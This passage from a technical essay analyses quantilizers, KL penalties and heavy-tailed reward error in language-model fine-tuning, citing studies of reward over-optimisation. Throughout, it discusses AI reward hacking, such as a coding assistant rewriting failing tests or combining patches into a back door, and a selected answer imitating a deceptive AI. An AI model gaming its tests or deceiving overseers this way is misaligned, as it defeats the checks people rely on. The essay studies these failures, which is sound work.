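(Where outputs tie, the divergence is lower.) For n = 100, the formula gives 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. A 0.01-quantilizer has the same cap of 100 but a divergence of 4.6 nats, because it raises the probability of every output it returns by the full factor of 100. Best-of-100 returns something from outside the top 1% about 37% of the time, so it is a slightly weaker optimiser.

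The lower divergence gives no extra protection against a rare and badly overrated patch, because only the cap on the ratio limits the damage. If the base policy writes such a patch once in a million attempts and the reward model scores it above everything else, both methods return it about once in 10,000.

### Many choices

One in 10,000 may be acceptable for a single patch, but an assistant writes many. Suppose an action that the base policy takes once in a million choices is disastrous. Over 1,000 independent choices, the base policy's chance of at least one disaster is

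$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1000}\approx 0.1\%$$

and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most

$$1-(1-10^{-4})^{1000}\approx 9.5\%$$

Across 10,000 choices, the figures are about 1% and 63%. The theorem still holds, because as long as the harm from separate choices simply adds up, the total is at most 100 times the base policy's. But the designers have to choose q for the whole period of use, because a base policy that is safe enough to quantilize for a thousand patches may be much too dangerous to quantilize for a million.

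The risk can grow further when harm depends on a combination of choices, because the ratios multiply. Taylor illustrated this with two games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its reward. The base policy picks numbers uniformly at random. A quantilizer with q = 0.125 in each game always names two numbers above 0.875, which the base policy does once in 64 attempts on average. If only such pairs cause harm, the harm becomes 64 times as likely, although neither game's ratio exceeds 8. The designers can restore the cap of 8 by ranking pairs by their total and sampling from the top 12.5%, but this lowers the average total from about 1.88 to 1.67.

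She also imagined a trading agent that buys or sells one share every minute, where the base policy is equally likely to do either. No single trade can have a ratio above 2. But another computer records each trade as a one or a zero and, after a million trades, runs the record as a program. A sequence of unremarkable trades could therefore encode a hostile AI. Taylor did not expect a quantilizer applied to each trade to produce this, but the example shows that assuming the harms of individual actions simply add up can be dangerous.

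A coding assistant poses the same problem, since several harmless-looking patches can together open a back door. Quantilizing each patch separately puts no useful limit on the risk from the combination. Quantilizing each word fragment would be much worse, because the ratios multiply across hundreds of fragments. Quantilizing whole projects keeps the cap, but a single selection from the top 1% then has to improve hundreds of patches at once, so it can't improve any of them much. MIRI listed poor behaviour in repeated games as one of the method's unsolved problems.

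### Where a trustworthy base policy comes from

The guarantee is relative to the base policy, which may already include dangerous actions. For example, if the base assistant rewrites the failing test in 1% of its patches and the reward model scores those patches highest, they make up 10% of a 0.1-quantilizer's output and all of a 0.01-quantilizer's. Raising q reduces their share, but only by adding mediocre patches. A good value of q exists only if the base policy writes good patches much more often than bad ones that score as well.

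Taylor suggested a base policy that weights each action by how likely a human is to take it. Nobody can write that distribution down, so in practice it would have to come from a model trained to imitate people, and that model's errors raise further problems. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a language model trained on human writing and prompted to answer as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. A single sample from the model is about as capable and about as safe as a random person who fits that description. The prompt can still fail, because some people who think of themselves as good are not.

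Drawing many answers and keeping the best one favours text in the style of unusual authors. If the request is for help with a biology problem, the chosen answer may imitate an exceptionally able biologist, perhaps more able than any now alive. It may also imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be such a biologist, if the model gives that text any probability and it scores well. The essay concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its generative model to the extent that it is more powerful.

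That is right about the guarantee, which weakens in proportion as q shrinks. Actual harm need not rise at the same rate, since it depends on whether the deceptive answers outscore the honest ones. One commenter replied that quantilizers should be compared with a system that maximises the score without any base distribution, and that they were meant to be safer than that. The reply holds only if the base distribution is safe. The commenter accepted this, and thought an unsafe training distribution was a bigger problem than the statistical trade-off. For a language model, it does seem the more serious problem. Designers can't tell from a prompt describing a good person whether the model's chance of a disastrous answer is one in a million or one in a thousand. If it is one in a thousand, the guarantee with q = 0.01 allows a disaster in up to one answer in ten.

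Computation limits the method too. A patch from the top 1% takes about 100 draws to find, and one from the top 0.1% takes about 1,000. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* expresses doubt that this can compete with using the same resources to train a larger model for longer. The commenter suggested training a second model on the selected outputs, so that users no longer have to generate draws that are then discarded. But such a model only approximates the selection, as Carey's networks did, so its density ratios are no longer guaranteed to stay within 1/q.

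## The KL penalty in language-model fine-tuning

A quantilizer limits in advance how much more probable any output can become. With a KL penalty, training instead maximizes the reward minus the penalty. The penalty is easy to add to ordinary reinforcement learning, but how far the policy moves depends on the reward scores, including incorrect ones.

### The objective and its solution

For a given prompt, training with the penalty maximises

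$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where r is the proxy reward and β sets the price of each nat of divergence. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective cancels the base policy and leaves

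$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the best policy.

The solution multiplies each output's base probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Only differences in score matter, so if one output scores 2.3β points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows tenfold. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little unless one knows the scale of the rewards. Lambert describes how, in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target divergence instead of a fixed β and used a controller that raised or lowered β by up to 2% at each update to keep the policy near the target. Developers who use the penalty now mostly set a small fixed β.

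### One overrated patch

Suppose the base assistant writes a certain bad patch once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model wrongly gives it 10 points and everything else 0. At β = 1, the patch's weight is 0.001 × e¹⁰, or about 22.0, against 0.999 for all other patches together. The optimal policy therefore writes it 22.0/23.0 of the time, or about 96%. Larger values of β reduce this sharply:

| β | Multiplier e^(10/β) | Probability of the bad patch | KL divergence in nats |
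|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,026 | 96% | 6.4 |
| 2 | 148 | 13% | 0.51 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 0.008 |

Even at β = 5, the bad patch is seven times as common as before, and a developer monitoring the divergence would see almost no change. The same setting also limits real improvements. A patch that deserves to score two points higher than its rivals becomes only about 1.5 times as probable relative to them, because the penalty applies in the same way whether a score is deserved or mistaken.

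If all scores lie within a range of R points, no density ratio can exceed e^(R/β), so the penalty caps the ratio, as a quantilizer does. With scores from 0 to 10 and β = 2, the cap is about 148. If scores have no upper limit, there is no cap, and heavy-tailed errors can do great damage.

### Korbak's case for the anchor

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Tomek Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley justified the penalty, which many researchers had regarded as a practical trick for keeping training stable. They read the formula for π\* as Bayes' rule, in which the base policy is the prior belief about what to write, the factor e^(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π\* is the updated belief. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, even if the reward is perfectly accurate. *RL with KL penalties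 is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a blog post Korbak based on the paper, illustrates this *distribution collapse* with a language model that received 1 point for any text containing the word "Paris" and nothing extra for repeating it. Training still drove the model to mention Paris as often as possible.

Korbak made his argument about safety in the discussion below the post. He suggested that web text may already roughly match human preferences. If so, developers could first train a model to imitate that text and then adjust its outputs slightly, and the reward model would only have to be right about text similar to web text. He added that a Bayesian shouldn't trust a reward model blindly anyway, and should keep some prior.

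How similar the text has to be depends on β. An output overrated by Δ points takes up much of the policy's probability if its probability under the base policy is around e^(−Δ/β) or more. With β = 1, an output overrated by 10 points reaches that threshold if the base policy writes it about once in 22,000 attempts. So the reward model has to be right about the base policy's rare outputs as well as its typical ones, and the comparison data will contain few of the rare ones.

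One commenter thought that staying close to web text was "more of a hack", and that developers should work out what they care about and optimise that, for example by rewarding variety if they want varied outputs. This commenter still valued the penalty for slowing the policy enough for the reward model or a human overseer to keep up. Another commenter disagreed because nobody may ever be able to give reliable feedback on a goal like telling the truth. If the feedback will always be flawed, staying close to existing data is an important protection against optimising the flaws. This seems the better argument for the penalty, since it only requires that web text be better understood than text far from it. It also implies that the penalty should be permanent, whereas the first commenter would drop it once rewards improved.

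Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, expected that any method of limiting how much the policy changes would work with the small amounts of optimisation in use at the time. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), then the usual training algorithm, already limits each update, so a well-tuned run might not need the KL penalty.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's measurements

Hilton also studied over-optimisation with Gao and Schulman in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring the true reward at each stage of training takes a great many human labels, which is expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of people. They used this *gold* reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters,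 on the rest. Then they optimised GPT-3 language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and vary with the reward model. Broadly, a measures the initial gain and b measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the later results up to n = 60,000, about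 10 nats. Larger proxies and more data both improved the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but brought no measurable gain in the gold score. It made the run settle earlier on the same gold-score curve, much as stopping training early would have done. This is consistent with the mathematics, because π\* has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same divergence, and its derivation does not involve the true reward. Gao and colleagues warned that the result might be sensitive to their training settings. PPO also restrained each update throughout, so they never compared the penalty with no restraint.

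They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement, so 10 nats under one method is not comparable to 10 nats under the other. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. Independent, normally distributed error in the proxy could not explain the fall in the gold score, because a higher proxy score would still mean a higher expected gold score, though the gain would be smaller than the proxy indicated. The errors must have had a different distribution or depended on the policy's behaviour.

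### Later measurements

Developers later adopted *direct alignment* methods, which train the policy on human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall with these methods, so over-optimisation doesn't require a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, one of the features that policies exploit, did not remove the over-optimisation.

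Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They model the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the average gain over the base policy is at most

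$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound combines two limits. For any positive t, a policy within K nats of the base policy can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, and the best choice of t turns this into σ√(2K). The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy knows nothing about the rest, so it can do no better than pick the best relevant response among those. The expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of a logarithm.

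The useful divergence budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. Doubling the number of labels adds about 0.7 nats, and multiplying it by ten adds about 2.3. Beyond that budget, the theorem predicts a plateau in the true reward, since further divergence can't add information that the data doesn't contain. It doesn't explain why the true reward then falls, which was the more worrying part of the earlier result.

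Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish the two, but a square root explained only 80.3%. The predicted curve had a clearer advantage with the larger proxies. The data are therefore stronger evidence against fast growth than for the exact formula. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy, so their results don't show whether the rule holds for reinforcement learning.

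### Recipes that drop the penalty

In 2025 much of the effort in reinforcement learning moved to *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In mathematics and programming, a rule can often check the final answer, so developers no longer need a learned reward model. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, modifies the algorithm *GRPO* and removes its KL penalty. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

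DAPO removed the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started, so "this restriction is not necessary". The reward was 1 for an answer equivalent to the correct one and −1 for any other. The training questions were changed so that every answer was a whole number, which made checking errors less likely. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 47% for an earlier DeepSeek model trained for twice as many steps. The paper lists how much each technique added to the 30% scored with ordinary GRPO, but the list has no entry for removing the penalty. DAPO therefore shows that good results are possible without the penalty, but not how much, if anything, its removal contributed.

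*UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, follows DAPO and removes the KL penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason while using tools, keeps the penalty in its written objective but disables it by setting the coefficient to 0.0. In Lambert's account of recipes for agents, the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and those of Kimi K2 and K3 had no reference policy. Lambert and his collaborators tested a small penalty in TMax, their recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. It made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out.

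These developers still limit how the policy changes during training. With long tasks, the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them can drift apart, and Lambert says this now causes more failures than drift from the initial model. Newer methods therefore discard updates where the policy has moved too far from the version that produced the attempt. DAPO similarly stops reinforcing a word fragment once its probability has risen 28% above its value in the version that generated the answers. This slows the change without capping the total, so after twenty rounds at that limit, a rare fragment could be more than a hundred times as probable as at the start.

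### Recipes that keep it or move the anchor

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an influential reasoning model, describes a compromise in which the team kept the penalty but periodically replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model. The team explained that the policy can move far from its original reference over thousands of training steps, and that they wanted to let it explore while keeping training stable.

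Resetting the reference to the latest policy after each round weakens the penalty's limit on drift from the base model. If the rewards stay the same and training reaches the optimum each time, every round multiplies the current probabilities by e^(r/β), so k rounds produce the same policy as one round with β/k. In the earlier example, one round at β = 5 kept the probability of the bad patch at 0.7%. Five such rounds are equivalent to one round at β = 1, which raises it to 96%, even though no round moved far from its own reference.

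The coefficients in use are also small. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, give DeepSeek-R1's as 0.001, and *Through the Valley* (2025), a study of long reasoning in small models, uses 0.0001. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, β = 0.001 multiplies a correct answer's probability relative to an incorrect one's by e¹⁰⁰⁰ at the optimum. A penalty that weak can steady training, but the policy stays near its starting point mostly because training stops long before the optimum.

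Some applications still use larger coefficients. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for assisting scientific peer review, uses 0.1 with a frozen reference model, with the stated purpose of preventing over-optimisation. These recipes differ partly because some developers trust their rewards more than others do. Lambert considers checkable rewards much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. That is probably right for a mathematics problem with a whole-number answer, but it is less clear for a coding agent that can edit the tests it has to pass.

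### Penalties that don't compute what they claim

Even with a substantial coefficient, training may not apply the penalty as the formula defines it. There are too many possible answers to compute the KL divergence exactly, so developers estimate it from the answers the policy produces. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examined two common estimates in *A Comedy of Estimators*. *K1* is −ln ρ and *K3* is ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ is the reference policy's probability for a word fragment divided by the trained policy's. Both give the right divergence on average, but training adjusts the model in the direction given by the estimate's *gradient*, which can still be wrong.

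The error depends on where the developers put the estimate. If they subtract K1 from the reward, the gradient is correct. If they add it to the *loss*, the quantity that the training software minimises directly, the computed gradient leaves out how changes to the policy affect which answers get sampled. The gradient of K1 then averages zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. Putting K3 in the loss, which GRPO made popular, gives a gradient that isn't zero but is still wrong. For a single word fragment, it is the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the trained one. That version mainly discourages the policy from dropping things the reference would write, and does less to discourage it from writing things the reference wouldn't.

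Shah and colleagues then used each arrangement to train models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems. K1 in the loss made training unstable, K3 in the reward made it collapse, and the other two arrangements were stable. K1 in the reward, the only arrangement with a correct gradient, gave better results on mathematics and on other kinds of task. The penalty also helped stabilise training on answers from outdated versions of the policy. Large systems commonly train on such answers to save time.

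*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a repair of this kind, which keeps the KL term but reweights K3 to correct for the answers having come from an older version of the policy. The uncorrected estimate is most wrong when the current policy gives a fragment far less probability than the reference does, because ρ is then very large. Earlier experiments that found the penalty useless or harmful may partly have been testing a faulty version of it.

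### Staying close without a penalty

A policy can stay close to the original model even without the penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies example answers, in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning, they used a simple reward for success and no KL penalty. The models learned the new tasks under both methods, but those that copied examples lost much more of their earlier ability.

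The researchers' explanation is that reinforcement learning is *on-policy*, meaning that the model learns from its own current outputs. It can only reinforce answers that it already gives with some probability, so it tends to reach a solution near its starting point, whereas training it to copy examples can move it any distance from there. In a small image-classification experiment, divergence from the base model on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. For language models, it explained 71%. When the researchers constructed the set of correct labels closest to the base model and trained a model to copy them, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that forgetting depends on how close the solution is to the base model, and not on the training algorithm as such.

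The result offers limited reassurance about oversight because it concerns a choice among policies that solve the task equally well. If the reward is wrong, the nearest policy with the highest reward still exploits the error. In the example of the overrated patch, that policy writes the bad patch every time, yet its divergence from the base model is only ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues also measured divergence from the base model to the trained one, the reverse of the penalty's direction. That measure suits a study of forgetting because it is sensitive to what the model has stopped doing, but it is less sensitive to new behaviour. If the bad patch goes from 0.1% of outputs to 10%, the divergence is 0.37 nats in the penalty's direction and 0.10 in the direction they measured.

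On-policy training doesn't always stay in a good region either. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with DAPO and saw its success on the training problems keep rising while its score on the AIME began to fall. The model had settled on ways of solving the training problems that didn't carry over to new ones. It wasn't exploiting an error in the reward, which was accurate. Huang and colleagues then went back to the best version, made it the reference policy, and resumed training with penalties of different strengths. Coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline, while a coefficient of 1.0 stopped it but also stopped the model from learning.

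They attributed the failure to the direction of the penalty, which stays small even when the policy abandons most of the reference model's methods and keeps a few shortcuts. As they raised the coefficient, the divergence that the penalty measures shrank quickly, while the divergence in the opposite direction, which rises when the policy abandons methods, shrank much more slowly. Their main runs used K3 in the loss, where its gradient is faulty. They report the same pattern with another estimate whose gradient is correct, which suggests that K3's gradient did not cause the failure.

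ARMOR adds one correct answer from the reference policy to each group of answers, so that training keeps reinforcing methods that the policy being trained might otherwise lose. It also replaces the KL penalty with an objective defined on a mixture of the two policies. With these changes, the validation score kept rising. But ARMOR requires a way to recognise correct answers, so it can't help where the supervisor's judgement is in doubt.

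### Natural sentences and harmful plans

A discussion on LessWrong covered how well such restraints protect against a policy that achieves its goal in a way nobody wanted. It started from a thought experiment about a device that brings about any outcome its owner describes. When asked to get the owner's mother out of a burning building, the device does so by blowing the building up. The writer thought that game-playing systems of the 2010s had often found solutions like this and that language models seldom did, although the MONA experiments produced some in language models.

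The writer's tentative explanation was that newer training algorithms limit how far each update shifts the probabilities of actions. A model would then be unlikely to blow up the building unless it had already succeeded with similar strategies. The writer acknowledged that this makes such behaviour less likely but does not rule it out, and that limiting changes in *outcomes* would be better than limiting changes in actions. Even with a limit on each update, the policy can reach a strange strategy gradually, provided that every step earns a little more reward.

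In a reply, one commenter doubted that the KL penalty constrains plans at all, and thought it works sentence by sentence. A strong enough penalty would make a model write natural English, but the model could still produce long, beautiful paragraphs whose natural conclusion is to cheat.

The KL penalty applies to plans as well as wording, since the divergence covers the whole output. Always adopting a plan that the base policy adopts once in a billion attempts adds 20.7 nats to the divergence. But many harmful plans are not that improbable. If the base assistant rewrites the failing test in 1% of its patches, always doing so adds 4.6 nats, which is less than 0.01 nats per fragment in a patch of 500 fragments. Slightly odd wording throughout the patch could easily add more. The penalty also doesn't depend on how much harm the plan could do, so it is the same whether the test belongs to a student's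 exercise or to the software of an infusion pump.

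## When reward errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty depends on how often the policy writes an unlikely output, but the reward for that output can be any size. If a reward model enormously overrates a few outputs, a policy can raise its average score by writing them occasionally, with little change in KL divergence. Whether this works depends on the *tail* of the error, which is how fast errors become rarer as they get larger. A tail is *heavy* if they become rarer more slowly than any exponential, and *light* otherwise. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed error, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL divergence close to zero, while their true reward is no better than the base policy's. They called this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

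### One patch in ten thousand

Write the proxy reward of a patch as its true reward plus an error. Suppose that under the base policy the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. Errors above 10 then occur in 1% of patches, and errors above a million occur once in a trillion. Now change the policy so that one patch in 10,000 has an error above a million, and leave everything else in proportion. With p = 10⁻⁴ and q = 10⁻¹², the divergence is

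$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\approx\;0.0018-0.0001\;=\;0.0017\ \text{nats}$$

The average error rises by at least 10⁻⁴ × 10⁶ = 100 points, and actually by about 200, because errors above a million average two million with this tail. At β = 1, the penalty for this is less than 0.002 points. The policy behaves as before on 9,999 patches out of 10,000, so if the true reward lies between 0 and 1, the average true reward can't change by more than 0.0001.

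More extreme errors give the policy even more reward per nat of KL divergence. If the policy raises the probability of an error larger than a trillion points to one in a million, it gains at least a million points on average, and the divergence is only about 0.00004 nats.

None of this works if the error has an exponential tail, meaning that it exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ. Making errors above one million occur with probability 1 in 10,000 still adds 100 points, but it takes about 100 nats. The minimum for adding 100 points is 95 nats, achieved by making all large errors somewhat more common. If the error has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the minimum is 5,000 nats.

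### Why the exponential is the dividing line

For a general tail, let F(t) be the base policy's chance of an error above t. The policy raises this chance to c/t, which adds at least about c points when t is large. The divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{F(t)}$$

If F(t) = e^(−at), this equals ac however large t is, so each point of gain adds a fixed amount, a. With a heavy tail, ln(1/F(t))/t shrinks towards zero as t grows, and so does the amount added per point. Since c can be any number, the gain has no limit.

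This argument is about the distribution of a single number, but a language model chooses word fragments one at a time. Kwa and colleagues showed that the argument still applies because the current text and the chosen fragment fully determine the text that results. Some set of fragment probabilities can therefore produce any distribution over complete texts, including one that multiplies each text's original probability by a factor depending only on its score. With that reweighting, the divergence between the new and original distributions of texts equals the divergence between their distributions of scores. An agent in a random environment can't always reweight outcomes this way, because its choices don't fully control them.

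They also proved that if the true reward has a light tail, a policy with a small KL divergence can gain only a little of it, however error and true reward are related. This limits only gains, so if some outputs have a disastrously low true reward, even one such patch in 10,000 could do great harm.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. With heavy-tailed error, the penalised objective has no maximum, so the result depends on the path training takes. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow, in which case the true reward could grow too. They were less hopeful about the method Ziegler and colleagues used, which holds the divergence at a target. Once the average proxy reward is very large, a policy that has to reduce its divergence loses less proxy reward by lowering the quality of its ordinary outputs than by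 exploiting errors less often.

### Light tails help only if errors are independent

If the error and the true reward both have light tails and are independent under the base policy, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. This is because the optimal policy multiplies each output's base probability by e^(r/β). When r is the true reward V plus an error X, that factor splits into e^(V/β) and e^(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the true reward improves exactly as it would with a perfect reward model at the same β. The policy also accumulates error, which increases its divergence from the base policy but does no other harm.

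Kwa and colleagues found the same contrast in a different kind of optimisation, where an agent picks at random from the actions that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the expected true reward returns to the base policy's average if the error is independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, but grows without limit if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential. This is because a very high total most likely combines a fairly high true reward with a fairly high error when the tail is light, but an ordinary true reward with one huge error when the tail is heavy.

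Independence is an unrealistic assumption, and weaker versions of it fail. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad patches exactly but makes errors on ordinary ones. In the paper's example, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The reward model is then right on average at every level of quality. Yet a patch that scores above 6 is over a million times more likely to be an ordinary patch with a large error than an excellent one. However high the threshold, the average true reward of the chosen patches stays below 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the best of the ordinary patches need the smallest error to pass.)

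The researchers thought this kind of dependence probably explains the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Alternatively, they say, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the public ones.

### The tails of actual reward models

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter one from OpenAssistant and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random word fragments and 16,000 shorter texts generated by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on the random sequences looked roughly normal. Starling's scores also looked roughly normal on the generated texts, but were ambiguous on the random sequences, where one outlier could indicate a heavy tail. The generated texts are the better guide because nobody would use random fragments as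 a base policy.

Sampling gives little information about events much rarer than one in the sample size, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring texts directly, repeatedly swapping fragments to raise Starling's score. The best result scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and Llama's probability of writing it was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that wrote this text 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain only about 0.019 points. (The paper prints 0.026, which doesn't match its other figures.) With the same divergence, a policy could instead write only texts from the highest-scoring 1 in 600,000 of Llama's outputs. The search therefore found no text that would give a policy a large gain for little divergence, though it covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

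Later measurements mostly agree. *BEACON* (2025), which presents a method for deciding when to stop drawing samples, plots scores from a Nemotron reward model. The scores are roughly normal for most questions, and the occasional outliers are low, so optimizing a policy for high scores doesn't push it toward them. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes public reward models as often light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

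Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated reward tails from 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts and found that the tails varied widely between prompts. But they had rescaled all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so a "heavy" tail in their paper means that many responses score close to the maximum. That matters for choosing among samples but is irrelevant to unlimited errors.

The most worrying measurement comes from an attack in which Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to exploit an 8-billion-parameter reward model by feeding it raw token IDs, which need not form sensible text. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than normal. This shows that training can reach extreme scores, but it doesn't establish the theorem's condition, which concerns the base policy's tail. The attack also bypassed the usual step of turning the output into text and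 pairing it with its prompt.

All these studies measured rewards rather than errors. If the reward is light-tailed, the error probably is too, since a heavy tail in the error would have to be cancelled by another heavy tail. But a reward model that gives the wrong score to one text in a million would pass every sampling test here. Kwa and colleagues expected future rewards to be riskier, because many real-world quantities have heavy tails.

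### Would anyone notice?

A developer ought to notice a score of a million, because training can reinforce only outputs that the policy has produced, and the software records the score of each one. In the example above, the base policy makes an error above a million once in a trillion patches, so a run of a hundred million patches would probably not include one. The policy could still approach such errors in stages. The largest error among the first million patches would typically be around 1,000, and reinforcing that patch might lead to patches with larger errors. But a score of 1,000 is conspicuous among scores close to 1, and a developer could read the patch.

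This is a good answer for a reward model whose scores normally span a few points, but a weaker one where enormous rewards can be genuine. If a trading agent reports an extraordinary profit, the cause may be skill or an accounting error, and the developer can't tell which from the size of the profit. The developer also has to check the training records, because an ordinary test of the finished policy would probably miss one bad patch in 10,000.

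### Bounded and pass-or-fail rewards

The theorem requires rewards without an upper limit, so it no longer applies if developers cap the score of each output. Capping only the average, for instance by passing it through a function that levels off, is not enough, because a few extreme outputs can still bring the capped average close to its maximum with almost no divergence. The policy then gains little reward by improving anything else.

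Capping can also make the reward worse. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its designers clip the rewards, the agent has no reason to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a large one.

Many of the recipes in the previous section already use a bounded reward, because an answer either passes or fails. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one number, the probability of passing, completely determines the distribution of such a reward. No output can score higher than any other pass, so an exploit has to be common to raise the average reward much. Suppose a coding agent never passes honestly, and the base policy rewrites the failing test in one attempt out of a million. To pass half the time, the agent must rewrite the test half the time. That requires a KL divergence of about 6.2 nats from the base policy,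 and the rewriting would be obvious to anyone who read a few patches.

A weak penalty won't prevent this. With a reward difference of 1 and the coefficient of 0.001 used for DeepSeek-R1, the policy gains far more reward from the exploit than it loses to the penalty. Pass-or-fail rewards therefore rule out catastrophic Goodhart, in which exploits are rare and incur almost no penalty, but not ordinary reward hacking. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with two possible outputs in which training with a KL penalty lowers the rate of truly acceptable outputs, even though the reward had appeared to predict acceptability before training. A pass-or-fail reward also doesn't measure how bad a passing patch is, so a patch that passes its tests but leaks passwords scores the same as a clean one.

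If the proxy's error is at most ζ on every possible output, then the policy that maximises the penalised proxy is guaranteed a true reward no more than 2ζ below the base policy's, because the proxy can be wrong by at most ζ about each of the two policies. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, extended this kind of guarantee to an algorithm that learns the reward as it goes, with rewards between 0 and 1. But the error limit has to hold even for outputs nobody has seen, and a learned reward model doesn't ensure that. If the model can give a worthless patch a score of 1, then ζ is 1 and the guarantee rules nothing out.

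### The chi-squared bound

Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the condition on every output with their definition of a proxy, which requires only a positive correlation r with the true reward under the base policy. To stop the policy from leaving the region where this correlation holds, they penalise the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the average density ratio over the policy's own outputs, minus one:

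$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right]-1$$

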